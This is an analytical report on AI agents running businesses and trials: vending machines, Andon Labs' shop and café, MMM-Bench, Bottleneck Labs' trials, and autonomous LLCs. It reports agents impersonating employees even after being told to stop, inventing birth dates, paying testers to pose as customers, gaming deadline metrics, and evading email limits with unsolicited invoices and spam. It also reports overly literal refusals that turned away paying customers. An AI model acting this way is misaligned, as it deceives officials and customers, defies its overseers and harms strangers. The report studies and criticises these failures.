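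| C compiler | A standing test for Claude models | Compatible with GCC, able to build Linux, some design features | Compiler test suites, GCC for comparison | A simple loop with task files and shared code | New tests and a way to divide the work on Linux |
| Shooter game | A short narrative game | Exact mission and observable requirements | A game engine and testing guidance | Planner, developer and tester | Network and model access restored |
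| Research campaign | A published experiment | Reproduce its result on two model sizes | The original result | Timed cycles, saved records and reviews | A daily visit, 25 escalations |
| DNA search | New reverse transcriptase systems | One research brief | A protein database and published literature | Paired agents for work and review | None during the search; people directed later analysis |

People chose the problem in every row, which the arrangement allows because the human sets the goal. The harness need not count against the agents' independence either, because a founder could buy one ready-made. The specifications and references are harder to replace. Instructions described as "short" can also be long. In Anthropic's protein-design trials, the agents received a protocol of about 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

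### Chosen successes in well-documented fields

These five projects are successes that their makers chose to publish. Outsiders don't know how many similar projects failed, so the five can't give a success rate. Four of them also had unusually good guidance. Browsers have public standards, C compilers have decades of tests and a working example to copy, a replication has a known answer, and shooter games follow familiar conventions. The compiler team had no internet access, but the model had almost certainly learned from the code of existing compilers during training.

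The compiler is the best evidence against the objection that these projects were chosen because they succeeded. Carlini gave the same project to models throughout the Claude 4 series. The earlier ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini therefore didn't pick the problem after seeing that it worked, and the improvement from one model to the next is real. Carlini also wanted to find the limit of what models could barely do, so that people could prepare for what later models would do reliably, and one success is enough for that purpose. The browser and the compiler were built with models from the winter of 2025–26. The longest tasks that agents can finish have grown several times over since then, so the defects in those two projects are a poor guide to current agents.

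The familiarity of the problems also matters less than it may seem, because most commercial software resembles something that already exists. Programmers have built far more booking calendars than browsers. A team of agents like Cursor's or Carlini's could probably build the salon service's software within 20,000 dollars if a person or the agents themselves wrote good enough tests.

But the reply covers only the parts of a project that have a reference to check against. Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC thousands of times a day at almost no cost. A team building a service for salons has no such reference for the price salon owners will pay or the features that would make them switch from their current system. It would have to offer the service to customers, wait for their response, and spend part of the budget on each answer.

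## Shops and cafés run by agents

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tested agents in businesses where finding out what customers want costs money. Its agents have run simulated and real vending machines and, since spring 2026, a gift shop and a café. They handled many of the individual jobs well, but at last report neither the shop nor the café had made a profit.

### A simulated year of vending

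In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with 500 dollars and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs 2 dollars a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

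The simulation includes problems Andon Labs had encountered with real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has to rely on its notes and reminders.

Epoch AI republishes the scores along with Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. As of September 2026, each model's score is the average of five runs.

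| Model or strategy | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 |

The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Still, GPT-6 Astra earned only about a quarter of the 63,000 dollars estimated to be possible. The top score has risen by about 822 dollars a month, and at that rate it would take nearly five more years to reach the estimate. Progress could well be faster, since Astra beat the next best score by more than 4,000 dollars. A typical person might also earn much less than 63,000 dollars.

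The score does not subtract the cost of running the model. That cost turned out to matter a great deal in the real businesses.

### Project Vend

For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging program Slack. Staff from Andon Labs refilled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

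Claudius was good at finding sellers of unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful goods. It was much worse at making money:

- A customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused its steepest loss.
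- It charged 3 dollars for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and didn't change course when a customer pointed this out.
- It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It announced an end to discount codes and brought them back within days.
- For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

The store lost more than 200 dollars that month, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

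The agent also behaved strangely for two days. On 31 March it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. On the morning of 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After people pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

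Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The company suggested firmer instructions, better search tools and software for keeping track of customers. For the second phase, Andon Labs gave the agent more advanced tools, which Anthropic says made it more reliable.

Better tools did not immediately make the agents profitable. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. The company concluded that the agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves.

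The report's examples support that verdict. One agent held a "happy hour" at which it priced everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, at $1. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay that bill with the credit. When somebody asked whether the offer made financial sense, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. In another case, people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received a laptop, because a person still had to approve each purchase.

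At one office, Andon Labs put two agents in charge of daily operations and a third above them as chief executive. The hierarchy remained stable but did little to restrain the agents. They encouraged one another in increasingly grand language, and the chief executive called a delay over refunds a "nuclear" crisis.

By June 2026, Andon Labs had completely changed its view of the vending machine at Anthropic. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson said the machine had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring. After a year, he did not think people could do much better.

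Petersson's view and the August verdict can both be right, because they are nine months apart and AI models improved a lot in between. A test by Fortune's staff partly supports both. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried hard to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, while the earlier agent had been fooled by a copied profile. But Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before, with the supplies arriving just in time.

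Petersson's claim is still hard to accept as it stands. He gave no accounts to support it, and his own company's estimate for the simulation implies that a good human strategy could earn four times as much as the best model. A possible explanation for the difference is that a fridge in one office gives a brilliant manager little room to outperform a competent one. The agent may also do worse with less friendly customers. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists talked a similar agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

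### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a business with rent and staff, a shop called Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna 100,000 dollars, a company credit card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the goods, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras.

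This is close to having a human set only the goal and the budget, although Andon Labs found the premises. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna replies to a commenter who wanted logs showing which decisions people had made. Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks a "Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. That would put it at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the agent turns to a human when it is stuck, but an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence.

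Luna sells books, candles, prints and games. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In its first weeks it made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large orders that the shop did not need, including too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Early revenue was only 2,000 dollars. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports co-founder Axel Backlund's view that Luna could handle individual tasks, such as buying goods and setting reasonable prices, but that a profit might need "something more strategic".

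By September the 100,000 dollars had shrunk to 60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the AI model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a reporter from SFGate, describes a shop with no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a can of soda, the reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone instead of paying the clerk at the counter, and Luna misheard "Olipop" as "lollipop".

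The loss of 40,000 dollars may not include all costs. Luna hired two full-time workers, and at 20 dollars an hour their pay would come to about 35,000 dollars over five months, before rent, stock or AI costs. Andon Labs may therefore be paying some bills from outside Luna's budget.

Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August and now runs on the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2 December 2026) shows an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet. This could be the remaining balance, which would mean Luna has spent almost three quarters of its money, or total sales, which would mean business has picked up considerably since the spring.

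### Mona's café in Stockholm

The café opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with bread and pastry suppliers. Three years earlier, when AutoGPT kept getting stuck in loops, few people would have expected an AI system to complete these tasks.

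Daily operations went much worse. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 120 eggs, though the café has no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

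Hanna Petersson, who works on the project at Andon Labs, says Mona repeated orders because the earlier ones were no longer in its context window. That could explain the gloves and napkins, but probably not the eggs, since Mona would not have learned from earlier orders that the café had no stove.

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the business. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes Mona as a stricter manager after the change, checking supplies down to the box and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. During a visit in June, most of the menu was unavailable, including cinnamon buns, which Mona had not ordered. Mona had also taken a booking for a 150-person event without telling the staff, and had scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere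 to leave the boxes.

The café spent its money quickly:

- In May it had sold more than 5,700 dollars' worth of food and drink, but less than 5,000 dollars of its budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press report. The same reporting put the budget at about 21,000 dollars.
- In June a screen in the café put the starting budget at 300,000 kronor, or about 28,000 dollars, and showed that 18,486 kronor were left. That is a loss of 94% in under three months, though part of it went on setting up.
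- In November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the cost of running the AI model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

The café had lost another 715 kronor by lunchtime on the day of the June visit. Even at that loss per day, the remaining money would have lasted less than a month. A budget stops an agent only if the person who set it lets the money run out, and somebody has probably topped up this one, because the café was still open five months later with very few customers.

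### Working for an agent

Agents need people for anything physical. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves at Andon Market. At the café, staff make and serve the coffee. AI now controls robots well enough for public trials of such work. Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Shanghai company Agibot had six robots do jobs from stocking shelves to preparing food in a 24-hour convenience-store demonstration. A one-day demonstration is no evidence that robots could replace a barista.

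The agents did well at hiring. Mona advertised on LinkedIn and stated in the first line that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates. Mona interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak by voice on a video call and sensibly hired him for his four years' experience of making coffee. An agent with a budget can therefore pay people to do the physical work it can't do itself.

Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so their livelihoods do not depend on an agent's judgment alone. Lichtenberg reports that the Stockholm café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, a result that reflects on the company as well as the agent.

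As managers, the agents have been more forgetful than harsh. Luna wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs then told it to search its notes for the policy and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompting. People at the company reviewed and carried out the decision, although news reports called it the first time an AI had fired a human. Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

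Employees' opinions are mixed. In an IEEE Spectrum article that Slashdot quotes, a clerk at the shop described Luna as a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He also felt that he was almost running the store himself while the AI kept a checklist. Luna mistook a built-in electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked him to remove it. In Stockholm, Mona refused to buy Grzelczak a proper sandwich fridge and bought a cheaper cold plate, but it agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance when he explained that they went bad.

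Mona, the café's AI agent, wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. After being told to stop, it used another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An agent that obtains permits by impersonating people creates a legal risk for whoever set its goal, who might not find out until an official complains.

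### Why vending improved more than the café

Lukas Petersson's explanation is that agents do better when the operation is simpler. A vending machine manager makes the same few decisions every week: what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. A bad price shows up in the accounts within days, and the agent can try another. Because there are few kinds of mistake, a handful of rules and tools can catch most of the expensive ones. For example, the software can keep the agent from selling metal cubes at a loss by requiring it to look up what an item costs before quoting a price. A person who approves every purchase can prevent a customer from getting a MacBook for 5 dollars.

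New kinds of mistakes come up all the time in a café. A stock ledger would probably have prevented the order for 3,000 gloves, but the eggs, the driver without a key and the need to tell staff about a large event would each have required a separate rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same problem in contracts, where nobody can list every situation in advance. A human manager in the kitchen would have noticed that there was no stove. Researchers have used experiments on memory to test whether agents can build up such knowledge from their own mistakes.

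Making a profit is also harder for a café. The simulated machine costs 2 dollars a day to keep in place, but a café has to pay for staff, premises and the model itself. At 60 kronor each, ten purchases would bring in 600 kronor, which would pay a barista for a few hours at most. Even perfect ordering could not make a café with so few customers profitable. Sales averaged at least 200 dollars a day in the first weeks, so many of the early visitors probably came out of curiosity. Mona would have to give them a reason to return, the kind of strategic decision that Backlund thought might be missing in San Francisco.

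A human manager might also have lost money, as new cafés and gift shops often do in their first year. Andon Labs did not give a human manager the same premises and budget for comparison. The ordering mistakes are stronger evidence of poor management than the losses, because an ordinary manager would have avoided most of those mistakes. Luna and Mona started with older models than the best ones available now.

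### Andon Labs as both operator and reporter

Andon Labs designs these trials, chooses the locations, supplies the software, employs the staff and publishes most of the results. It has reasons to publicise both failures and successes. It describes the café as a controlled environment for finding out how agents fail, and amusing failures attract attention to that work. But it also wants to build businesses that run without people. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage. However, its own staff approved purchases in 2025 and reviewed Luna's decision to dismiss a worker in 2026.

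Reporters confirmed some of the problems in person when they found an empty shop and a café without most of its menu. The financial figures are harder to check because they come largely from Andon Labs' screens, and the main evidence that the vending machine at Anthropic succeeded is Petersson's own account. More outside evidence may come from Pion, a version of Andon Labs' platform announced in September 2026. It lets other people hand a business to agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and a bank account, and is a research preview with a waiting list.

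## Agents given cash and told to start a business

Andon Labs also used Pion for *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December 2026. This test was harder than running a shop because the agents had to think of the business themselves, and it is probably the closest test so far of giving AI only a goal and a budget. The name recalls Suleyman's million-dollar test, although each business started with only 1,000 dollars.

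### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Three models took part: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each started five businesses and tried to make as much profit as possible. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists what every business received: a US bank account, a debit card, an account with the payment company Stripe, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents. Andon Labs also set four rules:

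- The agents could not send sales messages to people who hadn't asked for them.
- Customers had to be able to get refunds easily.
- The business had to deliver within 24 hours.
- It had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by simply asking a chatbot.

The 15 businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours, and all of them lost money. Spending in the table is the sum of revenue and losses.

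| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

Astra ranked first because it lost the least, although it sold nothing. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. Its best ideas served people in a hurry. One business took in 316 dollars from four energy reports, which builders need for permits. Another printed funeral programmes on the day they were ordered and took in 338 dollars from two customers. That business had the highest revenue but also the largest loss, 503 dollars, so it must have spent about 840 dollars. Fable's other five sales brought in only 44 dollars in total, and four of them were for a business called Santa Picked Up.

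Every sale came through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had reached 4% with the same advertisements and prices, its revenue would have been about 1,640 dollars, and its five businesses together would have lost about 70 dollars instead of 1,013. These figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

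The models also differed in how often they asked for human help. Astra filed 21 requests and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon was the most independent and completed tasks that the other two sent to a human. Some of this independence came from dishonesty. Neon twice entered invented birth dates in sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have. The number of help requests is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent can work alone, since it would rank Neon first.

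Faisal writes that Andon Labs allowed no human help. The rule may have covered business decisions and still let people do chores such as sign-ups, but the requests make it doubtful that all three models worked entirely alone.

### Why the winner sold nothing

All 15 businesses ended with less than the 1,000 dollars they each started with, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them. Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra spent an average of 65 dollars per business on advertising. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

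Ranking agents by profit over three days rewards those that keep their money, because a new business usually spends money before it earns any. Suppose an agent spends 300 dollars on different advertisements in the first three days, takes in 100 dollars and finds out which advertisement works. From then on it makes 20 dollars a day. After three days it has lost 200 dollars, and after two weeks it is 20 dollars ahead. An agent that keeps its money has made nothing at either point, so it ranks higher in a three-day contest.

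Astra gave up on its ideas when it had hardly tested them. An agent that spends 89 dollars, discovers that nobody wants the product and returns the rest has saved its owner a lot of money, but Astra hadn't discovered that. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item from 新智元, reports that Andon Labs said Astra's conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. If Fable spent most of its money on advertising, each click cost it about 2.60 dollars, so 65 dollars would buy about 25 clicks. Even a business that sells as well as Fable's did would get no orders from 25 clicks about two times in three.

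Someone who provides 20,000 dollars for a booking service would not consider it a success to get back 19,900 dollars and no service. A better test would run for months, or at least score revenue and customer satisfaction along with profit. Revenue per dollar spent is a fairer measure of how well each agent could sell. Fable took in 41 cents for every dollar it spent, Neon 9 cents and Astra nothing.

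### Five businesses per model, at Christmas

With five businesses per model, one bad result changes the averages a lot. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would fall from $203 to about $128. Losses vary so much among each model's businesses that luck could easily explain why Fable ranked behind Astra or ahead of Neon. Luck is a less likely explanation for Fable's lead in sales, because four of its five businesses sold something and only one of the other ten did.

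The season matters too. The launch fell on the Monday after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year in the United States. More people were buying, but large retailers were also competing for the same advertising space. In February, a Santa business would have done worse and a permit service might have done better.

Andon Labs did not run the same test with human founders. Most people would probably also fail to invent a business, launch it and make a profit in 77 hours. The only human benchmark is the 4% figure, which is hard for a two-day-old website to match because it has no reviews or returning customers. Some of the difference between 1.7% and 4% may therefore reflect the age of the business rather than the agent's skill.

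Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Fable could be called close if the cost of the model is ignored, but the other two models are not close. Three days of sales can't show whether any of the 15 businesses would have kept its customers.

### One app, 350 dollars and a deadline

Earlier in 2026, the company Bottleneck Labs had run two trials with fewer rules. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the July trial, in which an agent took over an existing product instead of inventing one. The product, GutCheck, was a simple iPhone app for people with irritable bowel syndrome and had 61 users. The agent, nicknamed Saul, had 24 hours, full control of a Mac, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card.

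Bottleneck Labs gives the prompt as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026), an article for the technology site InfoQ, reports that the full instruction was longer and harsher. It told Saul that this was the company's last review, and that the company would close for good unless revenue and users grew significantly. Money left in the bank and results after the deadline would not count.

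Saul began sensibly by checking the company's cash, users and subscriptions, identifying parts of the app to improve, and deciding that finding customers mattered more than further programming. It then spent most of the day looking for a place to advertise. It couldn't get its posts through on Reddit or Product Hunt, a website for announcing new products, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. It asked the founder of a patients' website for permission to promote the app there, and he agreed. When a check for bots stopped Saul from posting, Saul asked the founder to post the message himself, and he agreed again.

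As the deadline approached, Saul tried to make its numbers look better in ways that didn't help the business. It sent many emails to people who had signed up to test the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free, giving up any hope of revenue. It also paid $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the job to encourage them to buy the app, a form of reward hacking in which the company would have been paying people to become its customers. The 24 hours ended before the testers arrived.

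GutCheck finished with 66 users and no new revenue. The headline loss was 447 dollars, but Saul's balance fell by only 99.50 dollars, from 350 to 250.50, which is exactly what the testers cost. The remaining 347.50 dollars or so was most likely the cost of running the model, which Bottleneck Labs also counted as a loss in its next trial. Saul's model processed 320.7 million input tokens, so this would come to a little over a dollar per million, a believable price when the harness mostly resends the same text. If so, running the agent accounted for more than three quarters of the loss.

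One run can't show much about agents in general. Readers whom 褚 quotes pointed out that the trial had no comparison group, that few human founders could raise revenue within a day, and that Bottleneck Labs had set no limits on emails, spending or price changes. One called it an advertisement rather than an experiment. The harness was also faulty. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and Google Chrome used up the computer's memory, which delayed Saul by three hours. But Saul had full control of the machine and never noticed the memory problem, which a competent person would have spotted.

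### Seven agents told to make money

In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reported a second, larger trial. Seven models each got 300 dollars, a Mac, an email address, a Stripe account and 72 hours. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." This time the agents had to find their own business, and their browsing tools could get past checks for bots.

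Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. No customer paid any of them, and their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that inspected public software projects for faults. It sent free reports to the projects' owners and offered a paid version. When its email provider stopped it from sending more emails, it bought a subscription from another provider, which soon blocked it too. It then got around its email limits by using Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice. It sent 50 invoices, for between 49 and 599 dollars each and 12,350 dollars in total, to strangers who had not ordered anything.

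Grok offered to rewrite people's CVs. It took hundreds of email addresses from discussions where programmers advertise for work, and emailed the programmers so often that one publicly complained of getting about three messages a day. When Grok reached a limit on its email, it sent invoices totalling $81 to get around it. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents after finding out and cancelled all the invoices, so none of the recipients lost money.

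Almost all of the other agents chose to be inactive for most of the 72 hours, and one called Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. This is harder to justify than Astra's inaction, which its ranking rewarded, because these agents were told to make as much money as possible in three days.

The agents spent about 360 dollars of their cash, while running the models cost around 2,800 dollars, or 400 dollars per agent. If the agents in MMM-Bench cost the same to run, their 15 businesses would have lost about 6,000 dollars more than the accounts show, over twice the published losses. This is a rough guess, because the models and their prices differ and an agent that sleeps for 40 hours costs little to run, but it suggests that the missing cost is large enough to matter.

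### Limits that nobody wrote down

A human manager told to "make as much money as you can" would assume that many things were off limits, such as billing people who have ordered nothing, writing again to people who have asked not to be contacted, and paying people to pretend to be customers. The instruction included none of these limits, which makes it an incomplete contract as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it.

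The agents did know something about the missing terms. Qwen 3.8 knew the norm well enough to question whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but then reasoned that the recipients had already received a free report, so an invoice for the paid version was "a legitimate sales action". It also treated an email limit as a technical obstacle, although the provider had set the limit to prevent exactly what Qwen was doing.

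Saul's instruction left out limits, and it also made unspent money worthless and anything after the deadline irrelevant. By that standard, annoyed users and a damaged reputation didn't matter. Some of 褚's readers compared this to companies that cut a department's budget the next year if it doesn't spend everything. They argued that buying users is a rational choice under such rules. Others answered that pressure doesn't excuse deception, because Saul could have reported that the goal was out of reach.

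The instruction was bad, but people with money at stake often give bad instructions. An agent that behaves well only under a carefully written instruction is no use to someone who sets just a goal and a budget. But a few limits are easy to write. Andon Labs prohibited unsolicited sales messages in MMM-Bench, and its agents advertised instead. The models there were newer than most of those in Bottleneck Labs' trials, so the rule may not fully explain the difference in behavior.

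Written rules don't cover every situation, and an agent can apply them too broadly. Neon invented birth dates, which no rule in Faisal's list mentions, while Astra applied the delivery rule to customers it could have served. To avoid both mistakes, an agent has to understand the purpose of the rules.

### Getting customers, accounts and computing power

All of these agents were trying to acquire resources. Greater skill would remove some of the obstacles they met, but agents would still face those that come from the law or from the rules of private companies.

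| Resource | What skill can solve | What skill can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Choosing a product, a price and an advertisement | Bans on spam and on automated posting |
| Bank account | Making payments, keeping within the balance | The bank's duty to know who its customer is |
| Identity | Filling in the form | The agent has no birth date or passport |
| Terms of service | Reading and following them | Authority to accept them for the owner; terms that exclude bots |
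| Computing power | Using fewer tokens | The bill, and a provider's own identity checks |
| Contracts | Finding suppliers and bargaining | A legal person has to be bound by the contract |

Agents struggle to find customers mainly because they lack the skill, and this is their largest skill gap. In MMM-Bench, the bank accounts, cards and advertising worked well enough for agents to sell things, but most businesses sold nothing. Finding customers is harder for a new website because it has no visitors until somebody pays to attract them. The vending machine at Anthropic that Lukas Petersson praised to Fortune was in an office full of people who passed it every day.

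Payments also look like a problem of skill, and agents are fairly good at them. Saul tried and failed to pay for its testers in three ways. It created a virtual card but couldn't get the security code, tried to log in to its second card with the wrong email address, and couldn't authorise a bank transfer through Stripe because it had no login for the bank. It then emailed the seller to explain that its cards didn't work and, after three hours of messages, persuaded the company to accept a direct bank transfer. The purchase was a bad idea, but the same persistence would be valuable when buying something useful.

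Opening the account is different, because banks have to establish who their customers are and software has no legal identity. In both companies' trials, people had arranged the bank accounts before the agents began. When a form requires a birth date, an agent can only give a false one, as Neon did, or ask a person, and better models won't change that. The owner can easily fix this by giving the agent the details of a real person who has agreed to be responsible, but then the human has supplied more than a goal and a budget.

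Bottleneck Labs also set up access to Apple's App Store in advance so Apple's human reviewers would not hold Saul up. This was reasonable for a 24-hour trial, but it removed one of the checks a new business would have to pass.

Bot checks stopped Saul in July. By the second trial, Bottleneck Labs had bought tools that got past them, but a website whose terms exclude bots can still close the agent's account. A founder whose sales depend on such a website could suddenly lose them.

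Astra's refusal to accept terms of service has a legal basis, because accepting them binds the business and Astra may have had no clear authority to do that. A sentence in the instruction allowing the agent to accept ordinary terms would probably settle most cases. US laws on electronic transactions already allow a program to form a contract that no person has reviewed, and the contract binds the person or company the program acts for, not the program.

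For larger commitments, the other side usually wants to know who the agent is acting for. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café and then handed the café over to its agent. With a company backing it, the agent could arrange the permits and supplier accounts that Landymore describes, so paperwork itself is not a major obstacle.

An agent can't act without access to a model, so computing power is the resource it needs most directly. At 400 dollars for three days, a business would have to earn more than 130 dollars a day just to pay for the agent that runs it. Fable's businesses each took in about 44 dollars a day, before paying for advertisements. Cheaper models and longer pauses would reduce the bill, but an agent that opened its own account with a model provider could run into identity checks. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't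 Save Fable 5* that in June 2026 Anthropic added a clause to its privacy policy under which Claude users may have to upload a government-issued ID "in certain circumstances".

These barriers also protect other people. Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs could cancel orders and invoices because they controlled the accounts. An agent that obtained its own bank account, payment service and computing power under a false name would be much harder to trace, and its victims would have nobody to complain to.

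### A company with no people in it

The legal problems would be smaller if software could control a company of its own. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that US law may already allow this. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common form of business whose owners are called members:

1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
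2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the document that sets out how the company makes decisions. It states that the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person leaves the company, which now has no members.

If the company continues to exist, it can own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program makes all its decisions. The law treats only the company as a legal person, but the program gets the practical benefits of that status by controlling the company.

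The most direct objection is that the company may not survive step 3. Under a model law that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that this is a default rule, which an operating agreement can replace. He also suggested having two such companies own each other, so that each has a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, objected that legislators never intended the statutes to be read this way and that courts would be unlikely to accept the reading. The method appears not to have been tested in court, so a founder who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

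A second objection concerns responsibility. A court can fine a company with no members until its money is gone, but it can't imprison anyone or ruin anyone's career. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that such companies were possible and thought this dangerous because criminals could use them. Some people who commented on Saul also argued that a computer shouldn't make management decisions by itself because nobody can hold it to account.

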